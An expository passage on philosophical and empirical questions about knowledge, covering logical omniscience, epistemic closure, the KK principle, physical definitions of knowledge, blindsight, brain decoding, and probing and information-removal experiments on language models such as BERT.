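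In another experiment, 133 participants read about Carolyn, who can sometimes read words that flash on a screen for 120 milliseconds. Most people get fewer than 1% right. Participants were told that she gets either 30% or 90% right, and that this time she correctly reported the word "corn", either by using her ability or by guessing. Her success rate made no significant difference to their answers. In the 30% version, about 80% said that she knew the word when she had used her ability, compared with about 25% when she had guessed. Turri concluded that people count a true belief as knowledge only if it comes from an ability, but that the ability doesn't have to be reliable.

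These results count against Dretske's theory because, as Turri points out, he defended it partly by its fit with ordinary judgments. But a survey can't refute the theory by itself, since a majority could be mistaken or could be using "know" loosely. The results matter less to a network designer, whose proofs hold whatever people call the computer's state.

The generality problem may also explain the results. Participants who read that Carolyn is right 30% of the time may suppose that her ability works perfectly on some occasions and not at all on others, and that this was one of the occasions when it worked. In a later experiment, Turri asked what would have happened if the screen had flashed "bowl" instead. Even in the 30% version, participants who read that she had used her ability tended to say that she would have reported "bowl". Turri noted that such questions are demanding and that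 people may not have taken the percentage into account. But if participants believed their answer, they thought that Carolyn was reliable on this occasion, and they were counting fewer possibilities than the experimenter had described. One could test this by telling some participants that she reads 30% of all words but nearly every four-letter word, and others that she reads 30% of words whatever their length.

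## Necessary truths, logical consequences and knowing that one knows

Changing R can change what a lamp knows about frost, but not what it knows about mathematics. The statement that there are infinitely many prime numbers is true at every point in R, whichever runs the designer includes, so by the strict definition the lamp knows this in every state. The same is true of every other theorem, and of a lamp with no bulb.

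The lamp also knows everything that follows from what it knows, and logicians call the two results together the problem of *logical omniscience*. Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, explains that this troubles people because someone who knew so much ought to be able to answer questions about it. One of his examples is Fermat's Last Theorem. By the strict definition, every thermostat knew in 1991 that the theorem was true, although nobody had yet proved it.

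### Theorems in the other theories

Dretske's definition gives the opposite result. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability of this given k alone was less than 1, and a theorem has a probability of 1 before any signal arrives. So no signal carries the information that there are infinitely many primes, and nobody can know this by receiving information. Dropping the requirement would be worse, because every signal would then carry the information that every theorem is true. A student who believed a theorem because a coin landed heads would know it. Dretske limited his theory to perception, so he could leave theorems out, but we still need an account of what a student gains by reading a proof.

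Nozick's third condition concerns what the student would believe if the theorem were false, but the theorem could not be false. Philosophers usually count a conditional whose "if" part is impossible as trivially true, so anyone who believes the theorem meets the condition. Nozick relied on adherence instead. The student with the coin fails that condition, because she would not have believed the theorem if the coin had landed the other way. But a man whose parents drilled the theorem into him from infancy meets it, even if he would have accepted a false one just as readily.

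Any belief in a theorem is also safe, since the theorem is true in all nearby situations. Some defenders of safety therefore require that the person could not easily have formed a false belief about a *different* claim in the same way. Someone who guesses that 17 × 23 is 391 is right, but he could easily have guessed 381. This seems the right kind of repair, but it requires us to decide which other claims count, which is the generality problem again.

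### Limits on awareness and computing power

Defenders of the strict definition have mostly accepted omniscience and said that it concerns a special kind of knowledge. As Seel reports, the logician Jaakko Hintikka suggested in 1962 that the logic describes what is *implicit* in someone's beliefs, meaning what would have to be so if they were true. Researchers then looked for a definition of explicit knowledge. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern gave each agent a set of sentences that it is aware of:

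an agent explicitly knows p if and only if Kp and p is in its awareness set.

An agent that has never heard of prime numbers then has no explicit knowledge about them. An agent can also know p and "p implies q" explicitly without explicitly knowing q, because q may be missing from the set. Kurt Konolige objected that this approach joins two unrelated pieces, a set of possible situations and an arbitrary list of sentences. The objection seems fair, because a suitable list can describe any pattern of ignorance without explaining why the agent is ignorant.

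Fagin and Halpern also proposed that an agent may keep its beliefs in separate compartments. Suppose that when the gardener plans her journey home, she believes the forecast of freezing, damp air, and when she reads her gardening manual, she believes that such air brings frost. If she never combines these beliefs, she doesn't conclude that there will be frost.

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi put the limit in the agent's computing power in 1994. They divide an agent's local state into an algorithm A and some data d. Asked about a sentence p, the algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?", and

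the agent *algorithmically knows* p if and only if A(p, d) = "Yes".

The algorithm is *sound* if it answers "Yes" only when the agent knows p in the strict sense, and "No" only when it doesn't. For example, a machine might test for primes by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors, and stop after 100 attempts. It finds that 91 is not prime when it reaches 7. To establish that 1,000,003 is prime, it would have to try every number up to 1,000, so it answers "?". It knows both facts in the strict sense but only the first algorithmically. Similarly, a cash machine that can't decode its bank's reply in time doesn't algorithmically know that the customer is in credit.

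This brings knowledge much closer to what a machine can do. But soundness can't distinguish a proof from a lucky guess about a theorem. Suppose a programmer guesses that 1,000,003 is prime and writes an algorithm that answers "Yes" to that sentence and "?" to every other. The algorithm is sound, because the machine knows every theorem in the strict sense. To exclude this algorithm, we would again have to ask how the programmer's method performs on other numbers.

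### Machines that use no logic

Seel thought that the problem disappears for machines that don't reason with sentences. He considered *reactive systems*, which respond quickly to their surroundings by simple mechanisms. An observer watches one of them without seeing its internal state. At first, many histories fit what she has seen. She rules some out as events unfold, and eventually the machine may do the same thing next in all that remain. She can describe these changes as changes in what the machine knows, and the description obeys the usual laws, including closure under logical consequence.

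However, the observer may need a long chain of reasoning to work out what the machine knows, while the machine just changes state. Seel writes that the agent "satisfies the logic, but doesn't use it". The observer's vocabulary also covers only the events relevant to the machine, so questions about number theory never arise.

That is a good defense of the strict definition as a tool for engineers, but it doesn't explain mathematical knowledge. A mathematician who finds a proof learns something, even though the theorem was already true in every possible situation. Seel concedes that the real problem is about people, and he expects an answer from formal theories of how communities create things like mathematics.

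Stalnaker suggested in *Inquiry* that the mathematician learns that a certain *sentence* expresses a truth. The sentence could have meant something else, so this is an ordinary fact that a person can fail to know. But the rules of a notation determine which of its sentences are true. If knowing the rules meant knowing everything that follows from them, anyone who knew them would again be omniscient.

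### The zebra

Most philosophers think that some version of closure must be true, although so far it has looked like a defect. In the version that Alspector-Kelly uses, someone who knows p, and believes q because p implies it, also knows q. If this were false, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn by deduction.

Dretske rejected closure in 1970 with the example of a visitor to a zoo who sees a zebra. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule that somebody has disguised to look like one. The visitor hasn't washed it or tested its DNA. Dretske held that she knows it is a zebra but doesn't know that it isn't a disguised mule. Sensitivity agrees:

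| What she believes | What would be there if it were false | Would she still believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a zebra | Some other animal, such as a rhino | No |
| It is not a disguised mule | A disguised mule | Yes |

Dretske and Nozick saw the failure of closure as an answer to skepticism. A person can know that she has hands, because she would notice if she had lost them in an accident. But she can't know that she isn't a handless brain in a vat, because a brain with the same experiences would also believe that it wasn't one. If closure fails, she can still know that she has hands even if the skeptic is right about the vat.

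Under the strict definition, the visitor can't know that the animal is a zebra without also knowing that it isn't a disguised mule. If R contains a run in which a disguised mule puts her in the same state, she knows neither claim, and otherwise she knows both. To get Dretske's result, that she knows only the first, we have to ignore disguised mules when we ask about the first claim and count them when we ask about the second.

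Probabilities support Dretske on one point. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 enclosures contain zebras, one contains a mule disguised as a zebra, and the rest contain animals that don't look like zebras.

| | Before she looks | After she sees something that looks like a zebra |
|---|---|---|
| It is a zebra | 0.1 | 0.9990 |
| It is not a disguised mule | 0.9999 | 0.9990 |

Looking makes it slightly *more* likely that the animal is a disguised mule, so she can hardly learn by looking that it isn't one. A defender of closure can answer that she didn't need to learn it by looking. If a probability of 0.999 is enough for knowledge, her background evidence about zoos was already more than enough to rule out the disguise. But Alspector-Kelly points out that on this account nobody ever learns anything by deducing it from a single premise, because a conclusion is always at least as probable as a premise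 that implies it.

It is also hard to reject closure only where one wants to. From "it is a zebra", the visitor can infer "it is a zebra or it is not a disguised mule". This is logically equivalent to "it is not a disguised mule", because no zebra is a disguised mule. Nozick and Dretske both accepted that a person who knows p can come to know "p or q" by inferring it from p, and that knowledge extends to logically equivalent claims. Together, these principles imply that a visitor who knows the animal is a zebra can come to know that it is not a disguised mule, so Alspector-Kelly concludes that both theories are inconsistent as they stand.

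### The red barn

Saul Kripke devised a case in which requiring sensitivity blocks an obvious inference. An area contains real barns and barn façades, and only the real barns are red. A driver who doesn't know this looks at a real barn and believes that it is a red barn. If it weren't a red barn, it wouldn't look like one, so her belief is sensitive. But if it weren't a barn, it would be a façade of some other color, and she would still believe that it was a barn. By Nozick's simple condition, she knows that it is a red barn but not that it is a barn.

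Fred Adams, John Barker and Julia Figurelli replied in 2012 that we have to hold the basis of each belief fixed. The driver infers that there is a barn from her belief that there is a red barn. If there were no barn, nothing would look red to her, so she wouldn't have that basis. Her belief that there is a barn therefore passes the test, as does her belief that there is a red barn.

Alspector-Kelly objects that this saves closure by granting knowledge where it should deny it. If the façades prevent an ordinary driver from knowing that she sees a barn, a fact about red paint that she has never heard of shouldn't restore her knowledge. This objection depends on the original judgment that the façades prevent her from knowing, and surveys on that judgment have given mixed results. Kripke's objection doesn't depend on it, because it is absurd that someone could know that a thing is a red barn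 without knowing that it is a barn.

### Closure and information

Jäger argues that Dretske's denial of closure conflicts with his own theory of information. Let e be an ordinary claim, such as "that is a zebra", and let h be a skeptical possibility that e excludes, such as "that is a disguised mule". Suppose a signal r carries the information that e. Then:

1. P(e | r and k) = 1, by Dretske's definition.
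2. e implies not-h, so P(not-h | r and k) = 1.
3. Dretske grants the skeptic that we can't be certain in advance that h is false, so P(not-h | k) < 1.
4. By steps 2 and 3, r carries the information that not-h.

So the look of the zebra carries the information that it isn't a disguised mule. The same argument shows that the sight of a hand carries the information that there is a material world, although Dretske had written that nothing indicates that there is one.

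Jäger then extends the argument from information to knowledge. The signal causes the visitor to believe that she sees a zebra, and this belief causes her to believe that she doesn't see a disguised mule. The signal carries the information that there is no disguised mule and has caused her to believe it, which is what Dretske's definition of knowledge requires. According to Jäger, Dretske agreed that the arguments were on target but was fairly optimistic about repairing the theory.

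Step 3 is the obvious one to resist. If it is already certain that there are no disguised mules, the signal carries no information about them, just as the lamp carries none about its own wiring. Dretske's channel conditions work this way, and closure then fails for information. But if the certainty comes from what the visitor already knows, she knows that there is no disguised mule, and closure for knowledge survives. If it comes from conditions she has never checked, Dretske gets the result he wanted, but he can no longer agree with the skeptic that the probability of h is above zero.

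He could also count disguised mules as possible when we ask about the disguise but not when we ask about the zebra. Avoiding step 2 this way requires two probability measures, because on any single measure not-h is at least as probable as e.

### Do people accept closure?

Defenders of closure often say that anyone who understands the word "know" accepts it. Turri, in *An Open and Shut Case*, notes that few other attitudes are closed in this sense. A man can be happy that his sister's broken arm is healing without being happy that it was broken, although a broken arm can't heal unless it was broken. So Turri tested whether people treat knowledge differently.

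In his first experiment, 145 people read about Mr. Maxwell, who has parked his car in space C8. Later an assistant asks whether the car is still there, since cars are sometimes stolen. Maxwell either looks out of the window or only thinks for a moment, then says that his car has not been stolen and is parked in C8. Some participants judged whether he knows that the car is in C8, and others whether he knows that it has not been stolen.

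| | Knows it is in C8 | Knows it has not been stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell looks | 88% | 95% |
| Maxwell thinks | 92% | 42% |

Perhaps people don't notice the conflict when they judge only one of the claims. In another experiment, Turri asked 80 participants to choose among four statements that each covered both claims. When Maxwell inferred where the car was without looking, 25 of 40 chose the statement that he knows the car is in C8 but doesn't know that it has not been stolen. Philosophers have called such statements "abominable". When he looked, only 3 of 40 chose that statement. Turri concluded that people may accept closure for what someone perceives, but not for what he infers.

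In *Epistemic Closure in Folk Epistemology*, Beebe and Monaghan replicated the result and then questioned it. When Maxwell looks out of the window, participants may think that he simply *sees* that nobody has stolen the car, in which case he doesn't need closure. So Beebe and Monaghan wrote stories in which the character can't settle the further question by looking. In one, a shopper sees a red table and concludes that it is not a white table under red light. Most answers to these stories conformed to closure, whether the shopper looked again or only thought about it.

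They also gave Turri's stories to 254 students and 208 professional mathematicians, who rated the claims from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). These are the average ratings when Maxwell only thinks about his car:

| | Knows it is in C8 | Knows it has not been stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.70 | 3.52 |
| Mathematicians | 4.13 | 2.46 |

Mathematicians violated closure significantly less often than students across the two stories. Beebe and Monaghan conclude that the other participants are mistaken to say that Maxwell knows where his car is after merely thinking about it. They may be right, but they counted anyone who denied both claims as respecting closure, so part of the difference could arise because mathematicians are more reluctant to ascribe knowledge at all. The mathematicians also still rated the first claim well above the second. The experiments make it hard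 to maintain that closure is obvious to everyone who can use the word "know", but they don't show that closure is false.

### Knowing that one knows

By the strict definition, a system that knows p also knows that it knows p, because whether it knows depends only on its local state. Philosophers call this the *KK principle*, and Dretske rejected it for people. In Jäger's account, someone who sees that there is beer in the fridge has received information about the beer, but she need not have received the information that her eyes are reliable or that what she received was genuine information. Rejecting the principle fits Dretske's wish to allow that frogs know things, since a frog presumably has no beliefs about knowledge.

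The philosopher Timothy Williamson has a more general objection, based on the limits of what people can tell apart, that applies even to someone who thinks hard about what she knows. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes a long row of rods, each so close in length to the next that the eye can't distinguish them, although anyone can see that the first and last differ. Being indistinguishable is therefore not a transitive relation, whereas being in the same local state is.

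In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson applied this to a Mr. Magoo, who looks at a distant tree that is in fact 666 inches tall. Magoo can't judge its height to the nearest inch, and he knows this about himself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. He knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it wasn't 0 inches tall, because his eyesight isn't that good.
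4. It follows from what he knows in steps 2 and 3 that the tree is not 1 inch tall. By closure, he knows this too.

Repeating the steps, he comes to know that the tree is not 2 inches tall, then not 3, and after 666 rounds that it is not 666 inches tall. But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false, so Williamson gives up the KK principle.

Giving Magoo a definite *margin for error* shows where it fails. Suppose he can exclude only heights that differ from the true one, 666 inches, by more than 60 inches. He then knows that the tree is at least 606 inches tall. But he would know this only if the tree were at least 666 inches tall, and he can't exclude 650, so he doesn't know that he knows it. He does know that he knows the tree is at least 546 inches tall. Each further "knows that" lowers the minimum by another 60 inches, so after 11 levels it is only 6 inches.

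Williamson argues that someone can know something even when the probability, on her evidence, that she knows it is close to 0. Suppose the minute hand of a clock without marks points at 10 minutes past, and someone can exclude only positions more than 5 minutes away from the hand's actual position. She knows that the hand is somewhere from 5 to 15. But if it were at 11, she would know only that it was somewhere from 6 to 16. So she knows that it is from 5 to 15 only if it is at exactly 10. If we count only whole minutes, there are 11 positions she can't exclude. If these are equally likely, the probability on her evidence that she has this knowledge is 1 in 11. If we count tenths of a minute instead, the probability falls to 1 in 101.

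### Instruments that know what they know

In *Luminosity and the KK Thesis* (2015), Stalnaker defended the KK principle for idealized knowers whose states carry information the way an instrument's states do. Such a state carries the information that p if, under normal conditions, the system is in that state only when p holds. If what counts as normal is fixed, whether a state carries this information depends only on the state, so the principle holds for the same reason as under the strict definition.

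A measuring device shows how this answers the argument about the tree. Suppose its reading is never more than 60 inches from the true height under normal conditions, and it now reads 700 inches. It has the information that the tree is between 640 and 760 inches tall, and any device with that reading has the same information. If the tree is exactly 640 inches tall, the device has the information that the tree isn't 639 inches tall. That contradicts Williamson's third step, which requires a margin around the true height, whereas the device's margin is around its reading.

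If Magoo's visual impression counts as a reading, like this device's, then he knows what he knows. But Williamson can reply that Magoo is no better at telling an impression of 700 inches from one of 701 than he is at telling the heights apart. Treating impressions he can't distinguish as a single state doesn't help. As with the rods, each impression would merge with the next until only one state remained, and Magoo would know nothing about the tree. The defense therefore depends on the idealization that a person's impressions are sharply separate states, as the states of a digital register almost literally are.

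Knowing what one *doesn't* know requires a further idealization. On the night with the bag of ice, lamp B is lit and there is no frost. Suppose that the lamp knows something only if it holds in the actual situation and in every normal situation where the lamp is lit. The lamp doesn't know that there is frost, since there isn't any. But it also doesn't know that it lacks this knowledge, because in normal situations the lit lamp does know that there is frost. The strict definition avoids this because it doesn't distinguish normal from abnormal runs in R. Williamson notes that John Cook Wilson, an Oxford philosopher who believed that knowing always includes knowing that one knows, also admitted that people in error are unaware of their ignorance.

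| | Strict definition | Margin around the true value | Information under normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows every logical consequence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always knows that it knows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always knows that it does not know | Yes | No | No |

The first two rows hold whenever we define knowledge as truth throughout any set of possibilities. They are idealizations only if we take them to describe what a person could say or work out. The last two rows depend on which possibilities a system can't exclude in each situation. Under the strict definition, these are the points with the same local state, so the last two rows follow. Williamson accepts this as a reasonable simplification for studying communication, as with the two generals, where the obstacles of interest are in the communication between agents and not in the agents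 themselves. He objects that computer scientists and economists have come to treat it as a fact about knowledge.

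## Whether information that nothing uses is knowledge

By the strict definition, the frost lamp in the empty greenhouse knows as much as the same lamp wired to a heater. This is convenient for a designer, who can add the heater later, but it also means that many ordinary objects know things.

### Rocks, casings and recorders

Flint wanted his physical test for knowledge to work without deciding in advance which parts of the world are agents, computers or beliefs. He imagined pointing to a region inside a sealed shipping container and claiming that knowledge is accumulating there, and he asked how somebody could check this using only physics.

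One way is to measure mutual information. Suppose the container holds a computer with a camera, which looks for an object and records its position in memory. We could repeat the search many times with the object in different places and calculate how much we could learn about the object's position from the computer's final physical state. We wouldn't need to know how the memory encodes positions, or even that the machine is a computer.

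But the computer's casing would also pass this test. Light from the object falls on both the camera and the casing, and each photon may dislodge an electron or break a chemical bond. These changes depend on where the object was, so the casing gains information about it. Similarly, a rock in orbit gains information about human affairs from light reflected by the earth. Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

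Some of his readers doubted that the casing has much information, because other things affect it too. Suppose a spot on the casing turns dark if it receives light from the object or a stray ray, but not both. If the stray ray is as likely to come as not, the spot is dark half the time wherever the object is, so it carries no information about the object. But if a second spot records whether the stray ray came, the two spots together show whether light came from the object. So the casing can carry information that no single spot carries. Another reader noted that this information disappears if we measure the casing less precisely, whereas a rough measurement is enough to read a computer's memory.

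Others accepted that the rock knows. One said that it does when we describe it in full quantum detail, but not when we describe only its shape and larger cracks. Another proposed using "knowledge" for bare mutual information and defining richer kinds on top of it, such as information that helps an object reach a goal. This is consistent, but it doesn't serve Flint's purpose. He wanted a way to find out whether a robot vacuum cleaner had learned human psychology, and he can't do that with a sense of "know" in which a rock already knows about human affairs.

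### A digital level of description

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint tried to exclude the casing by ignoring most physical detail. A *digital abstraction layer* sorts a system's physical states into groups, so that knowing the present group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but to predict what a computer will do next, we only need to know whether each cell is in its high or low state. Most groupings don't have this property. For example, the Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Knowing only whether each row has an even or odd number of cells on isn't enough to predict which it will have at the next step.

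Flint proposed that knowledge is mutual information between the digital state of a region and the detailed physical state of the whole system. Under this definition, the contents of a memory and the information in DNA count as knowledge, but stray marks on a casing do not.

One of his readers found a flaw in this. The whole system includes the region, so its detailed state settles the region's digital state and leaves no uncertainty about it:

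I(D; S) = H(D) − H(D | S) = H(D) − 0 = H(D)

A memory full of random noise therefore gets the highest possible score. Flint conceded that his proposal doesn't explain, as he had hoped it would, why a computer that draws a diagram of its own processor gains self-knowledge while a rock, which is trivially a perfect map of itself, does not. We can repair the definition for knowledge of the surroundings by comparing the memory only with what lies outside it, but then the definition no longer covers self-knowledge. It's also doubtful that the proposal excludes rocks. A permanent scratch today predicts a permanent scratch tomorrow, so grouping a rock's states by their scratches seems to produce a digital layer too.

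What made Flint give up the proposal was a computer that just stores every image from its camera. Its memory is digital, and it has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a computer that uses the images to build a model. Processing can never add to this information. If Z is computed from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

For example, suppose the air in the greenhouse is equally likely to be freezing and damp, freezing and dry, mild and damp, or mild and dry. A memory that stores both readings carries 2 bits about the weather. If the machine replaces them with a single bit that is 1 only when the readings are freezing and damp, which means that frost is forming, the memory carries only 0.81 bits about the weather. The old and new memories both carry 0.81 bits about frost, so mutual information does not increase when the machine works out that there is frost.

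Flint thought it strange to say that replacing data with a model always reduces knowledge. He would be mildly concerned to find that his vacuum cleaner stored its sensor data, but much more concerned to find that it was deriving theories of psychology from that data. It seems right to answer that the model contains no more knowledge than the data but makes that knowledge easier to use, though we then have to say who is to use it.

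### The chart on the sunken ship

If information must be used to count as knowledge, recordings that a go-kart stores but never reads do not count. But neither does Flint's unread chart on the sunken ship, even though a visitor could have watched the crew draw it.

In the discussion of *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, one reader replied that a visitor could also open the go-kart and find accurate recordings. If the chart counts as knowledge because someone could have read it, the recordings count too. This reader distinguished how much knowledge a region contains from how easily a given agent can extract it. The chart and the go-kart both contain knowledge, but the go-kart can't access its own recordings. The chart is also easier to use, because a navigator can steer by it at once, whereas someone would have to work out the shape of the track from the sensor data.

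Another reader suggested that we call the chart knowledge because we expect charts to have readers. This explains why we treat the chart differently from a casing, but it also means that whether the chart is knowledge depends on who is around to read it. A simpler explanation may be that the people who surveyed the coast knew its shape. If an automatic plotter had drawn the chart on an unmanned ship, it would seem less strange to say that nobody ever knew the coast's shape.

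A third reader proposed a definition that mentions the agent. A chart contains knowledge about a coast, accessible to a helmsman, to the extent that he can make his steering depend on the coast by looking at the chart and not at the coast itself. He is actually using this knowledge if four things are true:

- Changing the chart would change how he steers.
- Without the chart, he would reach port in fewer situations.
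- With the chart, seeing the coast as well would help him little.
- If he weren't using the chart, seeing the coast would help him a lot.

The third condition excludes other kinds of help. An encouraging letter from home might change how the helmsman steers and help him reach port more often, but seeing the coast would still help him a great deal.

For an unused chart, the reader suggested asking whether a small change, such as carrying it aboard, would lead the helmsman to use it. On this view, 10,000 hours of film of the coast contain the same knowledge in a less accessible form, because the helmsman would have to watch them first. But a helmsman on the other side of the world has no reason to use the chart unless we change his goal, and the reader left this problem open. Garrabrant's definition avoids it because it depends on what an agent could do, not on what the agent wants. A chart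 on the seabed gives nobody the ability to follow different policies for different coastlines, but a helmsman who has the chart could do so wherever he is going.

### Wires that respond to edges

If knowledge does require use, how much use is enough? The roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that had no central model of the world and argued that most intelligent behavior doesn't need representations. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, observed that these robots were full of wires whose signals varied with features of the world, such as the edges of objects. If such signals counted as representations, Brooks's robots would need representations too.

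The robots also used these signals. In one of Kirsh's examples, a robot that collects drink cans might start moving its hand whenever its view stops shifting and a streak of red appears. But Kirsh wouldn't say that this robot has the concept of red. A creature with that concept can grasp that apples and paint can be red, and can consider whether something else might be. Similarly, someone who can judge that 5 is prime must be able to make other judgments about 5, such as that it comes after 4. A vision system's signal for an edge lacks this flexibility. Only the next stage of visual processing uses it, and the system can't store it for later or apply it to anything else.

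The chart's information could be used for many purposes but is used for none, whereas the wire's is used for the only purpose it could have. If knowledge requires concepts in Kirsh's sense, the use condition is too weak, because a reflex can meet it without having concepts. But Kirsh thought that praying mantises certainly have no concepts and that dogs may have only elements of them. Anyone who agrees with Dretske that a frog might know things will probably want a weaker requirement than having concepts.

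### Blindsight

People, too, can have information that guides some of their responses but they can't report. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, leaves a person blind in part of the visual field. Yet some patients who say they see nothing there do better than chance when they have to choose an answer. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* lists reports of this *blindsight* for letters, colors, motion and facial expressions.

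*Lights from the Dark* tested two such patients with striped patterns, some of them moving. In their normal fields, both were right at least 96% of the time. These are their results in the blind field:

| Patient | Still stripes | Moving stripes |
|---|---|---|
| LF | 53.9% | 41.1% |
| SL | 55.0% | 65.6% |

Only SL's result for moving stripes was significantly better than chance. She said she had "a feeling of something appearing in the blind field" but no idea which way the stripes ran. If the two answers were equally likely and she made both kinds of mistake equally often, her answers carried about 0.07 bits of information about the moving stripes in her blind field, compared with 0.95 bits in her normal field.

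Information about the stripes therefore guided SL's answers without any belief that she acknowledged. By Dretske's definition, she doesn't know the answer unless she has such a belief. Radford would say this isn't decisive, because his quiz-taker knew a date without believing his answer. But the quiz-taker had learned the date, whereas SL was wrong about a third of the time. Her results are good evidence that information can guide a response without acknowledged belief, but a poor example of knowledge without belief.

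Some researchers also doubt that blindsight patients see nothing. A person who is unsure about a very faint impression might say "no" when asked whether she saw anything, but use the impression when forced to choose. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* therefore let SL rate her experience on a scale from 0 to 3. When the stripes were easy to tell apart, she reported no experience of their direction on 39.5% of trials and a brief glimpse on the rest. She was at chance on both kinds of trial, so the glimpse didn't help her here.

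Blindsight is also far from universal. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, twelve patients who were blind in half of the visual field each did four forced-choice tasks. Their scores ranged from 44% to 55%, and none differed significantly from chance.

### Patterns in the brain

Brain scans can show where the brain carries information, but it's harder to show where the brain uses it. In a typical experiment, people in a scanner look at different kinds of objects, and a computer program learns to identify the kind of object from the pattern of activity in one brain region. If the program succeeds with new scans, the pattern carries information about the object. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* calls this potential information, because the experimenter can receive it. It is actual information only if the rest of the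 brain receives it too.

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, looked for this difference between information the brain carries and information it uses while people judged the category of a shape. If people rely on a pattern to do the task, the pattern should be less clear when they get the answer wrong. The researchers compared the retinotopic cortex, whose areas are laid out like maps of the visual field, with the lateral occipital cortex, which is farther along the visual pathway. Patterns in both regions carried information about the category, but only in the lateral occipital cortex were they clearer on correct trials. Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain uses only some of these patterns to perform the task. More recent work, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites, also indicates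 that category information is present across much of the visual system, but only some of it predicts how people categorize what they see.

*Decoding the Brain* objects that information in a brain region may predict behavior even if the brain doesn't use it. The information may merely accompany what the brain relies on, perhaps in a form that the brain would have to convert before acting on it. Information that a system does use can also fail to predict behavior. Suppose the greenhouse lamp lights on every frosty night, but the relay to the heater sometimes jams. The lamp is equally bright whether the seedlings live or die, although the heater depends on it. Similarly, people might need the patterns in the retinotopic cortex for the task, even if their errors arise at a later stage.

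Failing to find information in a scan doesn't show that it is absent. *Decoding the Brain* describes an experiment on the parts of a monkey's brain that respond to faces. In some of these areas, recordings from single neurons show that they strongly distinguish individual faces, but a program given scans of the same areas couldn't tell the faces apart.

A more direct test is to switch a region off. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, neurons in a region called LIP become more active as the evidence builds up. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that silencing these neurons had no effect on such judgments in one experiment, although in others it changed which side monkeys preferred when they could choose freely. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes some experiments in which silencing LIP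 on one side of the brain biased the monkeys' choices, and another that found no effect.

One possible reason is that the brain makes up for the loss. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports that four monkeys, trained to judge either the motion of dots or the order of two flashes, compensated for the loss on two time scales. Similarly, if either of two frost sensors can switch on a heater, disconnecting one doesn't stop the heater from coming on, even on a night when that sensor would have switched it on. So disconnecting a part can show that a system uses it, but if nothing changes, the system may still use it.

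### Erasing a property from a network

Experimenters can control an artificial neural network much better than a brain, because they can change a single internal signal and run the same input again. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer to produce a prediction. To find out what information the numbers contain, researchers train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the numbers and the property. Like mutual information, a probe shows only that the information is there.

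Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, an early language model, used the information that probes could find in its representations. They trained a probe, removed the part of the representation it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no such probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from what remained. Because removing anything might do damage, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions from the representation for comparison.

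Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. This is a high figure because BERT could see the words it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 90% | 13% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
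| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

The probes could detect where phrases began and ended, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Removing information about parts of speech hurt its predictions much more than random removal did. Removing information about grammatical relations also hurt them, but this result is less clear because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

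Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier and no longer need them by the last layer. The result also depends on the task. When they hid the words and BERT had to guess them from context, it got 57.7% right. Removing information about where phrases end lowered this to 56.2%, while removing information at random lowered it to 57.3%, so the phrase information may have had a small effect.

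The original experiment's method of removing information has since turned out to be rather crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested it on three properties. For two of them, removing information at random did more harm than removing the property, which would suggest that the model didn't use the property. Two more precise methods did not produce this result. The experiment's main lesson still stands, but its figures for particular properties are less certain.

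### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Researchers now often combine removal with *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removal tests whether a model's behavior depends on some information, while patching tests whether that information is enough to produce the behavior.

Sometimes a model both contains information and uses it. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), probes recovered a running count and the current position in a sequence from two language models with an R² of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect. In one of the models, patching the part of the activity that carried these numbers changed its next prediction far more than patching random parts of the same size.

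A probe's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, in which probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer. Changing the activity along a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points on Chameleon's behavior. In BAGEL, the effect was −7.3 points, not significantly different from zero, and changing 16 directions didn't produce a selective effect either.

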